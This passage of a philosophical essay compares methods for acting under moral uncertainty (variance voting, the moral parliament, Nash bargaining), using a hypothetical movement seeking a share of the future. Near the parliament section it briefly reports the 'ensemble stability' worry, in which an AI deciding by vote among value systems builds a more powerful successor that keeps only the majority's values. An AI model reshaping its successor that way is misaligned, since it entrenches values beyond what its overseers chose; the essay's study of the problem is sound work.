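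But according to the theory, a reversal is also more important when the gap between two options is larger. Multiplying the chance of a reversal by its importance gives the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between pairs of options is twice the variance. On this reading, equal say requires equal variance. The paper favors this reading because voting power seems to depend on how much a vote can achieve as well as how often it matters.

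The proof assumes that whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are. This assumption fits exclusion poorly, since anyone who can exclude the movement can normally include it too. The argument is still a reasonable case for using variance as a default, but it can't show that A and L have exactly equal say over this decision.

### How the prior determines R

To apply the method to the movement, suppose that every option people could ever face is like excluding the movement, including it or entering open conflict with it. As before, these are worth 10, 0 and −90 on A, and 0, 10 and −5 on L. A real list would be far longer, but three options are enough to show how the weights affect the result.

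If open conflict has a weight of 0.10 and the other two options 0.45 each, the mean on A is 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 90 = −4.5, and the average of the squared values is 0.45 × 100 + 0.10 × 8,100 = 855. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of about 835 and a standard deviation of 28.9. The same steps on L give a standard deviation of 5.6. Since each error loses 10 on its own theory, R is 28.9/5.6, or about 5.1. Other weights for open conflict, with the rest split equally, give other ratios.

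| Weight of open conflict | Standard deviation on A | Standard deviation on L | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 28.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 | 45.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 0.88 |

Theories A and L are the same in every row, and only the prior probability of open conflict differs. Yet someone with a credence of 0.8 in A should exclude the movement in the first two rows and include it in the last two. The prior therefore substitutes for the missing exchange rate.

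The choice of statistic matters as well. With a weight of 0.10 for open conflict, the measures that emerge from the two formal arguments give these results:

| Quantity made equal | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the median | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Average gap between pairs of options | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| Range | 6.7 | 0.87 |

R also depends on how the variance is averaged. The table pools all options, whereas *Statistical normalization methods* favors finding the variance within each possible decision and averaging the results. If three decisions in ten offered all three options and the other seven offered only exclusion and inclusion, each option would have the same overall weight as in the pooled calculation, but R would be 4.6.

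### Can a prior bear this weight?

Using people's current credences about which options they will face would make the exchange rate shift whenever they learned something. If the movement bought weapons, and the weight of open conflict rose from 0.01 to 0.10, R would rise from 2.1 to 5.1. People could also choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another. A fundamental prior avoids both problems because no evidence can change it.

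Gustafsson objects that it is implausible that what people should do now depends on their past priors. Two people could agree today about every fact and have the same credences in A and L, yet one should exclude the movement and the other include it because they started with different expectations about war. Pivato complains that the weights are there only because the method needs them, and this seems true of the prior too. The prior's stability is a reason to prefer it to current credences, but stable weights can still be wrong, and the idea of equal say doesn't determine how probable open conflict should have seemed before any evidence.

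Philosophers disagree about whether there are correct priors. On a subjective view, a person's prior is just a psychological fact about them, while an objective view holds that rationality limits which priors people may have, perhaps to a single one. *Statistical normalization methods* does not settle this. If the subjective view is correct, each person dividing the future may have a different value of R, and they would have to agree on one prior before they could use the method together. The paper notes that combining different people's preferences already requires a fixed set of credences. That is a fair point about social choice in general, but here the agreed credences would also determine how badly off the movement has to be, on L, before its loss counts for more than A's.

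### Doctrines with one concern

Because the standard deviation covers all options, L has less influence over exclusion when more is at stake on L in other choices. Suppose the movement's doctrine also attaches great importance to daily worship, and that people face just four equally weighted options. Excluding the movement is worth 10 on A and 0 on L, while including it is worth 0 on A and 10 on L. Holding worship is worth 0 on A and 100 on L, and neglecting it is worth 0 on both. The standard deviation is 4.3 on A and 42.1 on L, so R is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.09. Without the worship options, R would be 1.

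The result is the opposite for a doctrine on which hardly anything else matters. The pattern-makers, who want to fill the galaxy with a geometric pattern, might value getting their share at 10 and every other option at 0. If giving them a share has a weight of one in a thousand, their doctrine's standard deviation is 0.32, and wrongful exclusion is a loss of about 32 standard deviations. If wrongful inclusion is a loss of one standard deviation on A, then R is 32 and the threshold is 0.97. With a weight of one in a million, R is 1,000.

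Variance voting gives each theory equal say over all decisions taken together, so a theory on which only a few decisions matter has its influence concentrated on those few. Variance voting therefore limits fanaticism overall but permits it in particular cases, such as the exclusion of a single-minded movement.

The same thing can happen when people normalize only theories they can't otherwise compare. MacAskill and colleagues would first put comparable theories on their shared scale, then equalize the variance of that group with the variance of each remaining theory. Suppose people have a credence of 0.75 in theories on which the pattern-makers are abhorrent, 0.15 in tolerant theories and 0.10 in the pattern-makers' doctrine. The first two groups share a scale on which wrongful inclusion costs one standard deviation and wrongful exclusion costs three. On those groups alone, the expected cost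 is 0.75 for including the pattern-makers and 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 for excluding them, so people should exclude them. But the doctrine adds 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 to the cost of excluding them, raising it to 3.65, so the pattern-makers get their share.

Exaggerating all of a doctrine's values equally would not help its followers, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. But they would gain a lot by persuading others that the doctrine has no views about anything except their share.

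### Theories with unlimited stakes

Many theories set no limit on how good or bad things can be. On total utilitarianism, for example, we can always improve a world by adding more happy people. Gustafsson objects that the variance of such a theory over all possible options may be undefined. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the variance can be finite if extreme options get little enough weight. This gives variance an advantage over range, which is undefined when there is no best or worst option.

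However, the variance is finite only if the weight on extreme options falls by more than a factor of 100 with each tenfold increase in the stakes. If it falls by exactly a factor of 100, each further step adds as much to the variance as the last, and the total grows without limit. If L's variance is infinite and A's is finite, dividing by L's standard deviation reduces every loss on L to zero, so R is 0 and L has no influence. If both variances are infinite, R is undefined.

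This problem is most serious for decisions about the long-term future, where the number of lives at stake could be astronomical. Capping the stakes would avoid an infinite variance, but R would then depend on the cap. Suppose options with ten times the stakes are ten times less likely, up to a cap of 10^30 lives. L's standard deviation is then roughly 10^15 lives. Raising the cap to 10^40 increases the standard deviation to about 10^20, which reduces R by a factor of 100,000. Physicists' estimates of how many people the universe could support would therefore affect the exclusion threshold, even in a decision about a movement that wanted a single planet.

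*Statistical normalization methods* admits that people will often have very little idea where an option ranks among all possible options. It defends the broad method as a standard for which choices are correct, and leaves open what rule people should try to follow. That defence is coherent, but setting a threshold for exclusion requires a number that people can work out.

### Simulated agents

In simple simulations, researchers can calculate the variance directly. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using software agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. Under one moral theory, all harms counted equally, and under the other, only harms that the agent caused counted.

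Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with a method they called Nash voting, which gives each theory a budget of votes and trains it to spend them to its own advantage. In a single trolley problem, Nash voting selected the option preferred by the theory with more credence, regardless of how many people were on the track, whereas variance voting favored diverting the trolley more strongly as the number grew. In a problem with three options, variance voting also selected a compromise when the credences were close, which Nash voting almost never did.

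Another experiment added a "doomsday" option, worth −300 on the first theory and −10 on the second. Neither theory favoured it, but its presence led agents using variance voting to leave the trolley alone in many cases where they would otherwise have diverted it. Open conflict affects R in the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over the situations an agent encountered, so averaging doesn't remove the effect if the terrible option is present in enough of them. The weights and the agent's behaviour also depended on each other, and they constructed an example in which neither stabilised.

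Later work has addressed fanaticism without relying on variance. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot with 99 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in a strict theory of duty. It can enter one of two rooms. The first is worth −1 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on the theory of duty, and the second is worth −2 and −1,000. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sends the robot to the second room, which averages about −12, compared with about −101 for the first. They prove that this rule is maximally fanatical by their definition. They propose averaging after discarding extreme values, or choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median.

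With only A and L, each option's median value is its value on whichever theory has more than half the credence. The median rule therefore sets the threshold at one half, whatever R is. Szabo and colleagues also assume that the theories share a scale. They think that large differences in stakes may be real features of the theories that normalization shouldn't erase. Their proposals limit what an exchange rate can do but don't help to find one.

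### What would an R of 5.1 mean?

*Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes three aims for equalizing variance and takes no position on which is correct. Someone might want to report how theories really compare. They might accept that a true comparison exists but adjust it so that theories with very high stakes don't dominate. Or they might think that no true comparison exists and want a fair way to decide anyway.

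Only the first aim makes R a claim about moral cost. An R of 5.1 would then mean that wrongful exclusion is 5.1 times as bad as wrongful inclusion. The paper reports that its authors disagree about whether equal say bears on this question. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it does not.

One of their arguments applies the humans-only and all-species versions of utilitarianism to three possible worlds. The first world is empty, the second contains 100 humans, and the third contains 100 humans and 800 animals. The natural values are 0, 100 and 100 on the humans-only theory, and 0, 100 and 500 on the all-species theory, which values each animal half as much as a human. The standard deviations are 47 and 216, so equalizing them makes a human worth less than a quarter as much on the all-species theory as on the humans-only theory. Someone who came to care about animals would therefore have to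 conclude that humans had become less important.

The movement's case produces an equally strange result. Suppose people decide that open conflict is worth −5 on A, instead of −90. With a weight of 0.10 for open conflict, the standard deviations on A and L are now equal, so R falls from 5.1 to 1 and the threshold from 0.84 to 0.50. Relative to wrongful exclusion, admitting the movement now counts as five times worse than before, although people have changed their minds only about open conflict and not about how bad the movement is.

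Economists might pursue something like the second aim by scaling down the preferences of someone whose desires are so strong that they would outweigh everybody else's. But this aim has a different drawback, which is that it can lead people to accept a large expected loss. Suppose the true R is 500 and people use 5.1 to limit L's influence. With a credence of 0.9 in A, they would exclude the movement, even though by the true ratio the expected loss from excluding it is more than 50 times that from including it. They would need a reason to think that sharing influence matters more than avoiding that loss.

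MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting only for the third aim, when there is no true ratio to override. On this understanding, a threshold of 0.84 comes from a rule for sharing influence between A and L. If the movement asked how much worse it would be to wrongly exclude it than to wrongly include it, people would have to answer that no such amount exists.

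## Does the moral parliament supply a ratio or do without one?

If variance voting is only a way of sharing influence between theories, people might prefer to share influence directly, without calculating an R. The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, is a model for doing this. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and people do whatever the parliament decides.

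In Bostrom's example, someone gives 10 percent probability to total utilitarianism and 90 percent to moral egoism. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues in return for winning on the few they care about most, so the egoist delegates get their way on the rest. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom was working on the idea with Toby Ord and described it as a metaphor that was still under-determined. Newberry and Ord later set it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

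### A lottery that only the delegates believe in

Under ordinary majority voting, 51 of 100 delegates would never need to bargain with the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 60 delegates vote to exclude the movement, it has a 60 percent chance of being excluded. Each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something for its support.

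A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. Bostrom, like Newberry and Ord, avoids this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, although the option with the most votes always wins. Real politicians would soon notice, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

The trick can go wrong when there are more than two options. Suppose 72 delegates want to exclude the movement but prefer three slightly different terms of exclusion, which get 24 votes each. The other 28 vote to include it. The 72 expect a 72 percent chance of exclusion however they divide their votes, so they see little reason to agree on one version, and inclusion wins with 28 votes. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion from 2014, includes a suggestion to put only two options to each vote.

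The parliament never compares choiceworthiness across theories. Credence alone sets each theory's number of delegates, and each delegate judges a deal in their own theory's units. If all of theory L's numbers were multiplied by a thousand, its delegates would bargain as before. As Newberry and Ord point out, this limits fanaticism, because a theory gains no power by assigning enormous importance to every decision.

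### One motion and nothing to trade

Suppose theory A has 60 delegates who favor excluding the movement, theory L has 40 who oppose it, and this is the only question to decide. Neither group has anything to offer the other. If the option with the most votes wins, exclusion passes whenever the credence in A is above 0.50, the same threshold as with an R of 1.

If the lottery is actually run, there is no threshold, because people exclude the movement with probability p, whatever p is. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would allow this lottery only if the two options were tied. That requires an R of 1.5 when p is 0.6 and an R of 9 when p is 0.9, so no single ratio matches the lottery at every credence.

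People could also divide the share itself. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar rule for charity, where donors split their money among the charities their theories recommend, in proportion to their credence in each theory. The movement would then receive 40 percent of the share it claimed. This suits L, on which half a share is worth more than half as much as a full one. But if a servant caste on one planet is nearly as bad as a servant caste on a hundred, A loses almost everything.

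None of these rules accounts for how much is at stake. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes an option that is vastly worse than the alternative on one theory but a tiny bit better on a slightly more probable theory. With only one decision to make, the parliament chooses that option. The contributor thinks we can't dismiss the case as artificial, because somebody might have to make one important decision on their deathbed.

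The same difficulty affects Newberry and Ord's main example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 40 delegates for a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30 for one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 for one that counts all animals, and 20 for a ban on eating pork. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 human-only delegates like the curry least, and nobody can offer them anything for giving up the pie. If they keep voting for the pie, the curry needs at least 31 of the 50 votes from the pig-counting view and the pork ban, including some from delegates who would rather have linguine. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict.

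### Trading votes over exclusion

Delegates can express how much they care about a motion when they can trade votes on another. Suppose excluding the movement is worth 10 to A and including it is worth 10 to L. They also disagree about a second motion, where getting their way is worth 2 to A and 20 to L. Without a deal, A has a 60 percent chance of winning each vote, so A expects 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and L expects 0.4 × 30 = 12. If L's delegates vote for exclusion and A's delegates give way on the second motion, A gets 10 and L gets 20, so both gain. If the second motion were instead worth 20 to A and 2 to L, both would gain from the opposite trade, and the movement would be included.

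| Value of the second motion | Expected without a deal | Result of the deal | The movement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to A, 20 to L | A 7.2, L 12 | A 10, L 20 | Excluded |
| 20 to A, 2 to L | A 18, L 4.8 | A 20, L 10 | Included |

The deals rely on comparisons within A's numbers and within L's, but not between the two. All 100 delegates vote as agreed, so the results are the same whether or not the lottery is real.

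The credence in A is 0.6 in both rows, and the motion on exclusion is identical. If we assumed that the decisions followed a cost ratio, we would infer that R was below 1.5 in the first case and above 1.5 in the second. But the movement and each theory's view of it are the same in both cases, so any ratio we infer from the parliament's decision depends on what else was on the agenda.

Perhaps this is just a form of normalization. If we equalized each theory's range over both motions together, R would be 0.4 in the first row and 2.5 in the second, and the verdicts would match the parliament's. One contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suspected that vote trading always corresponds to some such rule, but another found a counterexample.

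A version of it for the movement has a second motion worth 20 to A and 5 to L. The second motion is worth twice as much as the first on A and half as much on L, so the two theories are mirror images. Any normalization that treats mirror images alike must double L's numbers, which makes R equal to 2 and the threshold 0.667. With a credence of 0.7 in A, people should exclude the movement.

Without a deal in the parliament, A's expected value is 21 and L's is 4.5. Both do better if L's delegates support A on the second motion and some of A's delegates vote to include the movement. If they divide the gains using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for such agreements, about two thirds of the votes go to inclusion. The movement gets its share, although normalization would have excluded it.

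A later comment in the same discussion adds that some normalization will always fit the result afterwards, but that it varies with the theories' preferences and people's credences. This makes it useless for setting a threshold, because people wanted R to find out how high their credence in A had to be, and here they would need to know the credence before they could find R.

### Compromise on a single motion

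The delegates can also agree on a third option. Suppose a supervised share is worth 7 to both A and L. With 60 delegates for A and 40 for L, the lottery between exclusion and a full share is worth 6 to A and 4 to L, so all the delegates prefer supervision and vote for it.

With 80 delegates for A and 20 for L, the lottery is worth 8 to A, so A's delegates won't all switch to supervision. But L's 20 delegates can offer to vote for supervision if some of A's do too, and both sides gain if 9 to 46 of A's delegates switch. Exclusion still has the most votes if fewer than 30 switch, and supervision wins if more than 30 do. The parliament's decision therefore depends on how hard each side bargains, which the model doesn't specify.

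Newberry and Ord regard compromise as one of the moral parliament's main attractions. They imagine two options, each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, and a middle option that is tolerable on both. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness picks the middle option only for a narrow range of credences and exchange rates. It never picks the middle option if some lottery between the two extremes is better on both theories.

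Many people would choose the middle option even then, and Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could too, though this would be difficult under their preferred version. If a supervised share were worth only 4.5 to each theory, A's 60 delegates would refuse it, since the lottery gives them 6. Delegates who maximize expected value under proportional chances voting will never all accept a compromise of this kind, because at least one side would prefer the lottery.

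### Who sets the agenda?

The parliament needs a rule about which motions to include, because other motions can change its verdict on the movement. Bostrom conceded in a comment on the original post that no such rule existed.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes a suggestion to add dummy bills when there are very few decisions. The delegates believe these bills are real, but nobody will carry them out. A theory with a lot at stake could then trade its votes on the dummies for support on the real motion. But either second motion in the table could be a dummy, so people who wanted to exclude the movement could invent the one worth 2 to A and 20 to L, and people who wanted to include it could invent the other.

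Another suggestion is that delegates make their deals before they know which decisions will arise. They would then need probabilities for every decision people might face, so the result would depend on a prior, as it does in broad variance voting.

Delegates might also make threats. Suppose a motion to build defences against asteroids is worth 100 to A and 1 to L. If L's 40 delegates threaten to vote against it, A's delegates expect its chance of passing to fall from 100 to 60 percent, an expected loss of 40. They would rather give way on exclusion, where their expected loss is only 6. A's 60 votes are actually enough to pass the motion, so the threat works only because the delegates believe a lottery decides the vote. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but had no full definition of it.

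### Cycles and separate votes

Newberry and Ord consider intransitivity a major theoretical defect of the parliament. When delegates vote on two options at a time with nothing to trade, majorities can form a cycle. The three theories about supervision that produced a cycle under narrow normalization produce the same one here: supervision beats exclusion, a full share beats supervision, and exclusion beats a full share. If delegates vote between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Limiting each vote to two options therefore prevents split votes but lets whoever sets the order decide the outcome.

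Separate votes can also produce a combined outcome that every theory ranks below an available alternative. Suppose people have a credence of one third in each of three doctrines, and each doctrine belongs to a movement that faces exclusion. Each doctrine assigns a value of 1 to excluding a rival movement and −5 to excluding its own. If the parliament decides the three cases separately by plurality, every exclusion passes by two to one. The total is then 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 according to each doctrine, whereas admitting all three movements would have scored 0.

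If the delegates considered all three cases together, they could agree to admit everyone. Newberry and Ord accept that larger agendas reduce the problem and that a single agenda covering every decision in a person's life would remove it. But nobody could work out what the parliament would do with such an agenda. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense, and convening the parliament for decisions with substantial moral stakes and fairly clear options. For dividing the future, this seems to favour deciding all claims to a share at once. That would protect the three movements, but the verdict on each would depend on which others had applied.

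Newberry and Ord also argue that intransitivity is nearly unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's 2013 finding that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid, or intransitive. This is a good reason not to reject the parliament for having cycles, but it gives no basis for choosing the order of votes.

### Other methods as parliaments

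Expected utility theory is widely accepted as the way to handle uncertainty about facts. No theory of how a parliament should work is as widely accepted, and Newberry and Ord admit that specifying the model fully may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

They also suggest treating the parliament as a framework that covers the other methods. Following the most probable theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible corresponds to approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness corresponds to range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. In both voting systems, delegates don't make deals or vote tactically.

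The parliament avoids comparing theories only as long as its delegates cast votes of equal weight. Under range voting, the problem of scale returns. Suppose A's 60 delegates each score exclusion at 10 and inclusion at 0, and L's 40 delegates each score inclusion at 10x and exclusion at 0, where x is the exchange rate between the theories, R. Exclusion gets 600 points and inclusion gets 400x, so exclusion wins if x is below 1.5. If the rules require every delegate's scores to run from 0 to 10, x is 1 and the threshold is 0.50. If they require delegates to report choiceworthiness honestly on a common scale, somebody has to define that scale.

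The choice of rules matters in practice too. The *Moral Parliament Tool*, made by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets users fill a parliament with worldviews and choose how it allocates money to charitable projects. Rethink Priorities tried it with delegates roughly matching the moral views that effective altruists reported in a 2019 survey. With the same delegates and the same nine projects, following the most popular worldview favoured projects against global catastrophes, ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and approval voting spread the money widely. Davis (2025), in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, considers the evidence for particular methods of handling moral uncertainty weak. If so, replacing an arbitrary exchange rate with a parliament might only move the arbitrary choice to the parliament's rules.

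### Should an abhorrent doctrine have delegates?

The moral parliament assigns seats by credence alone, so a doctrine with a 1 percent chance of being true gets one delegate in a hundred, however repugnant it is. On one reading, theory L is the movement's own doctrine. Its delegates would then vote on whether the movement gets a share, which can seem perverse if the doctrine is abhorrent.

Barring the delegates of the movement's doctrine could decide the case. Suppose A, which favors exclusion, has 48 delegates, a tolerant theory has 42 and the movement's doctrine has 10. On a single motion, exclusion fails by 48 votes to 52, but it passes by 48 to 42 if the doctrine's delegates are barred. People would need a standard for when a doctrine is too likely to be abhorrent to be seated, so they would need an exclusion threshold before they could convene the parliament.

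There is also a principled case for seating delegates by credence. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) discuss the principle that governments should enforce only laws they can justify to every reasonable person. They argue that if moral uncertainty is the reason for this principle, people should count as reasonable largely when their views have a significant chance of being right. Judging people by the content of their views would instead bring in a contested moral theory at the start. The same reasoning applies to delegates.

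However, the number of seats depends on whose credences are used. Barrett and Schmidt distinguish people's actual credences from rational ones, and suggest that a high credence in a deeply racist view may be irrational. If only rational credences count, a doctrine that people find plausible out of prejudice loses seats. A third option is to treat the spread of beliefs in a society as the society's own credences. The movement could then gain delegates by recruiting followers, even if nobody had found a better argument for its doctrine.

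A few delegates can be enough to win an issue that matters far more than any other under their doctrine. Suppose theory A has 90 delegates and the doctrine has 10. Excluding the movement is worth 10 under A, and including it is worth 100 under the doctrine. Winning a second motion is worth 100 under A and 1 under the doctrine. Without a deal, each side's chance of winning a vote equals its share of delegates, so the expected value is 0.9 × 110 = 99 for A and 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 for the doctrine. If A wins the second motion and the movement is included, each gets 100. A's delegates will therefore agree to include a movement that people are 90 percent sure is abhorrent. The doctrine's delegates would gain nothing by claiming that inclusion was worth 100,000, because A's delegates accept the deal to win the second motion.

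Delegates could also try to remove one another. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reports a problem that workshop participants in Boston called ensemble stability. They imagined an AI that decides by a vote among several value systems and is designing a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represented only the majority's values, and the participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. One reply is that delegates who believe in the lottery would agree in advance never to support such a motion, since it might exclude any of them. But those who expected the first chance to exclude their rivals might refuse.

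People dividing the future have some protection against this. Excluding the movement doesn't change their credence in its doctrine, so the doctrine's delegates would return for the next decision. That protection would disappear if only the value systems that received a share could raise the next generation of decision-makers, who might give the doctrine no credence.

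## Can bargaining set a threshold without a common scale?

The moral parliament often leaves open which deal the delegates would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by applying the Nash bargaining solution directly to moral theories, without voting. Their model uses each theory's own numbers and people's credences, and needs no exchange rate between theories.

It does need a disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed to follow if the theories fail to agree. In a wage negotiation, this might be a strike. An option's gain on a theory is its value minus the value of the disagreement point. People raise the gain on each theory to the power of their credence in that theory, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product. For theories A and L, the product is

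(gain on A)^p × (gain on L)^(1 − p).

An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on both theories.

As before, excluding the movement is worth 10 on A and 0 on L, and including it is worth 0 on A and 10 on L. Suppose failure to agree means open conflict, worth −90 on A and −5 on L. Compared with conflict, excluding the movement gains 100 on A and 5 on L, while including it gains 90 on A and 15 on L. With a credence of 0.9 in A, the product is 100^0.9 × 5^0.1 = 74.1 for excluding and 90^0.9 × 15^0.1 = 75.2 for including, so including is better.

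If we multiply all of L's values by 1,000, both products grow by the same factor, 1,000^0.1, or about 2. They become 147.9 and 150.1, so inclusion still has the larger product. Adding a constant to L's values changes neither product, because the constant cancels when we subtract the disagreement point. The choice of unit and zero therefore can't affect the result.

### A lottery in place of a threshold

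Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow lotteries between options as well as single options. Their first proposition concerns two options that the theories rank in opposite orders, with the disagreement point set at each theory's worst available value. The solution is then a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with probability equal to people's credence in that theory.

For the movement, the worst value is 0 on both A and L. If e is the chance of exclusion, the gains are 10e on A and 10(1 − e) on L. With a credence of 0.8 in A, the products are as follows.

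| Chance of exclusion | Gain on A | Gain on L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 6.06 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest where p/e = (1 − p)/(1 − e), or e = p. Certain exclusion gives no gain on L, so its product is zero. People should therefore never exclude the movement outright while they have any credence in L, which means there is no exclusion threshold. If people can divide the share, and half a share is worth half as much as a full one on both theories, they can get the same result by giving the movement a fraction 1 − p of what it claimed.

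This changes if there is a good compromise, such as a supervised share worth 7 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, with values in these proportions, people should choose the compromise with certainty whenever their credence in either theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.8 in A, the formula gives a one-third chance of exclusion and a two-thirds chance of supervision. This settles the case of 80 delegates for A against 20 for L, which the parliament left open.

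### Getting a threshold from the disagreement point

With a different disagreement point, the formula can recommend excluding or including the movement for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for this. Applied to the movement, it says that people should include it for certain when (1 − p)/p is greater than the product of two fractions:

- the loss on A from including instead of excluding, divided by the gain on A from including instead of fighting
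- the gain on L from including instead of fighting, divided by the loss on L from excluding instead of including.

With open conflict as the disagreement point, these are 10/90 and 15/10, and their product is 1/6. People should therefore include the movement for certain when p is below 6/7, or 0.857. Exchanging the roles of the two theories shows that people should exclude it for certain when p/(1 − p) is greater than 10/5 × 100/10 = 20, which means p is above 0.952. Between these credences, the chance of exclusion is 10.5p − 9, which is 45 percent at a credence of 0.9.

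Each fraction compares differences within a single theory. On A, the drop from inclusion to conflict is nine times the drop from exclusion to inclusion. The calculation uses this ratio and a similar one for L, but never compares a unit of A with a unit of L, so the two bounds are well defined even if there is no exchange rate between the theories.

People who object to lotteries can also get a single threshold. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest, for their own bargaining theory, that people could do whatever the lottery makes most likely. Here exclusion becomes the more likely result at a credence of 0.905, which corresponds to an R of 9.5. Comparing the products for the two options without a lottery gives almost the same threshold, 0.912.

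Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points without settling on one: the worst available value on each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance to determine the decision equals people's credence in it, and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing. What "doing nothing" means for the movement depends on whether it already has the share.

| If the theories fail to agree | Value on A | Value on L | Result |
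|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst value from the two options | 0 | 0 | Exclude with chance p |
| A lottery picks which theory decides | 10p | 10(1 − p) | Exclude with chance p |
| The movement goes without a share | 10 | 0 | Always exclude |
| The movement keeps a share it already has | 0 | 10 | Always include |
| Severe conflict | −90 | −5 | Include below 0.857, exclude above 0.952 |
| Milder conflict | −10 | −5 | Include below 0.40, exclude above 0.80 |

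In the third and fourth rows, any change from the existing situation would make things worse on one theory, so no change is eligible. The last two rows differ only in how bad conflict is on A. Someone with a credence of 0.82 in A should include the movement if the conflict would be severe and exclude it if the conflict would be milder, even though nothing about the movement's share has changed on either theory.

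### Is conflict a fair basis?

In a negotiation between people, the disagreement point affects the outcome because it is what would really happen if they failed to agree. A worker who can survive a long strike is in a stronger position and may refuse an offer that ignores this. But theories A and L are two possibilities that the same people are considering, so nobody has to get the theories to accept an offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if such theories disagreed, and would choose whichever disagreement point gives the most satisfactory results overall.

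Choosing the disagreement point that gives satisfactory verdicts is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it is a circular way to find a threshold. People would have to know which verdicts about exclusion were satisfactory before they could choose the disagreement point. Working out R from a judgement about what the threshold should be is circular in the same way.

If excluding the movement could start a war, people should include that risk in the value of exclusion. With a 5 percent risk, excluding the movement is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on A, instead of 10. The severity of a war then weakens the case for exclusion whatever disagreement point people use. Open conflict may seem a less arbitrary disagreement point because it is a real danger, but using it would count the severity of war a second time. That severity would also affect the bargain even if people were certain that exclusion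 would be peaceful.

It would also reward the movement for arming itself, as narrow normalization would. The effect is stronger if the movement's doctrine glorifies war. Suppose L is that doctrine, and open conflict is worth 2 on L, which makes fighting better than exclusion. Certain exclusion is then ineligible, and the chance of exclusion can't exceed 80 percent. With a credence of 0.99 in A and severe conflict as the disagreement point, the movement would still have a 30 percent chance of a full share.

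Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this kind of result under the heading of fanaticism. Their model, like the parliament, is less prone to it than maximizing expected choiceworthiness. But a theory with very little credence can still determine the outcome if disagreement would be far worse according to its rival. If open conflict were worth −1,500 on A and −5 on L, a 1 percent credence in L would be enough to give the movement a full share for certain.

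Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a way to avoid all of this by leaving out open conflict: take each theory's worst value only from the Pareto frontier, as they did for normalization. But this returns the disagreement point to 0 on each theory, which leaves no threshold.

### One decision or several

The formula can also give different results depending on whether people consider decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and illustrate it with an example. Jenny faces two choices: she can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but it matters much more that the money goes to reducing extinction risk. On common-sense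 morality, giving the money to homeless people is slightly better, but it matters much more that Jenny doesn't kill.

| Jenny's plan | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers the two decisions separately, with the disagreement point at the worst value on each theory, she should toss a coin for each. She might therefore kill somebody and give the money to homeless people, which is bad on both theories. If she considers the decisions together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both.

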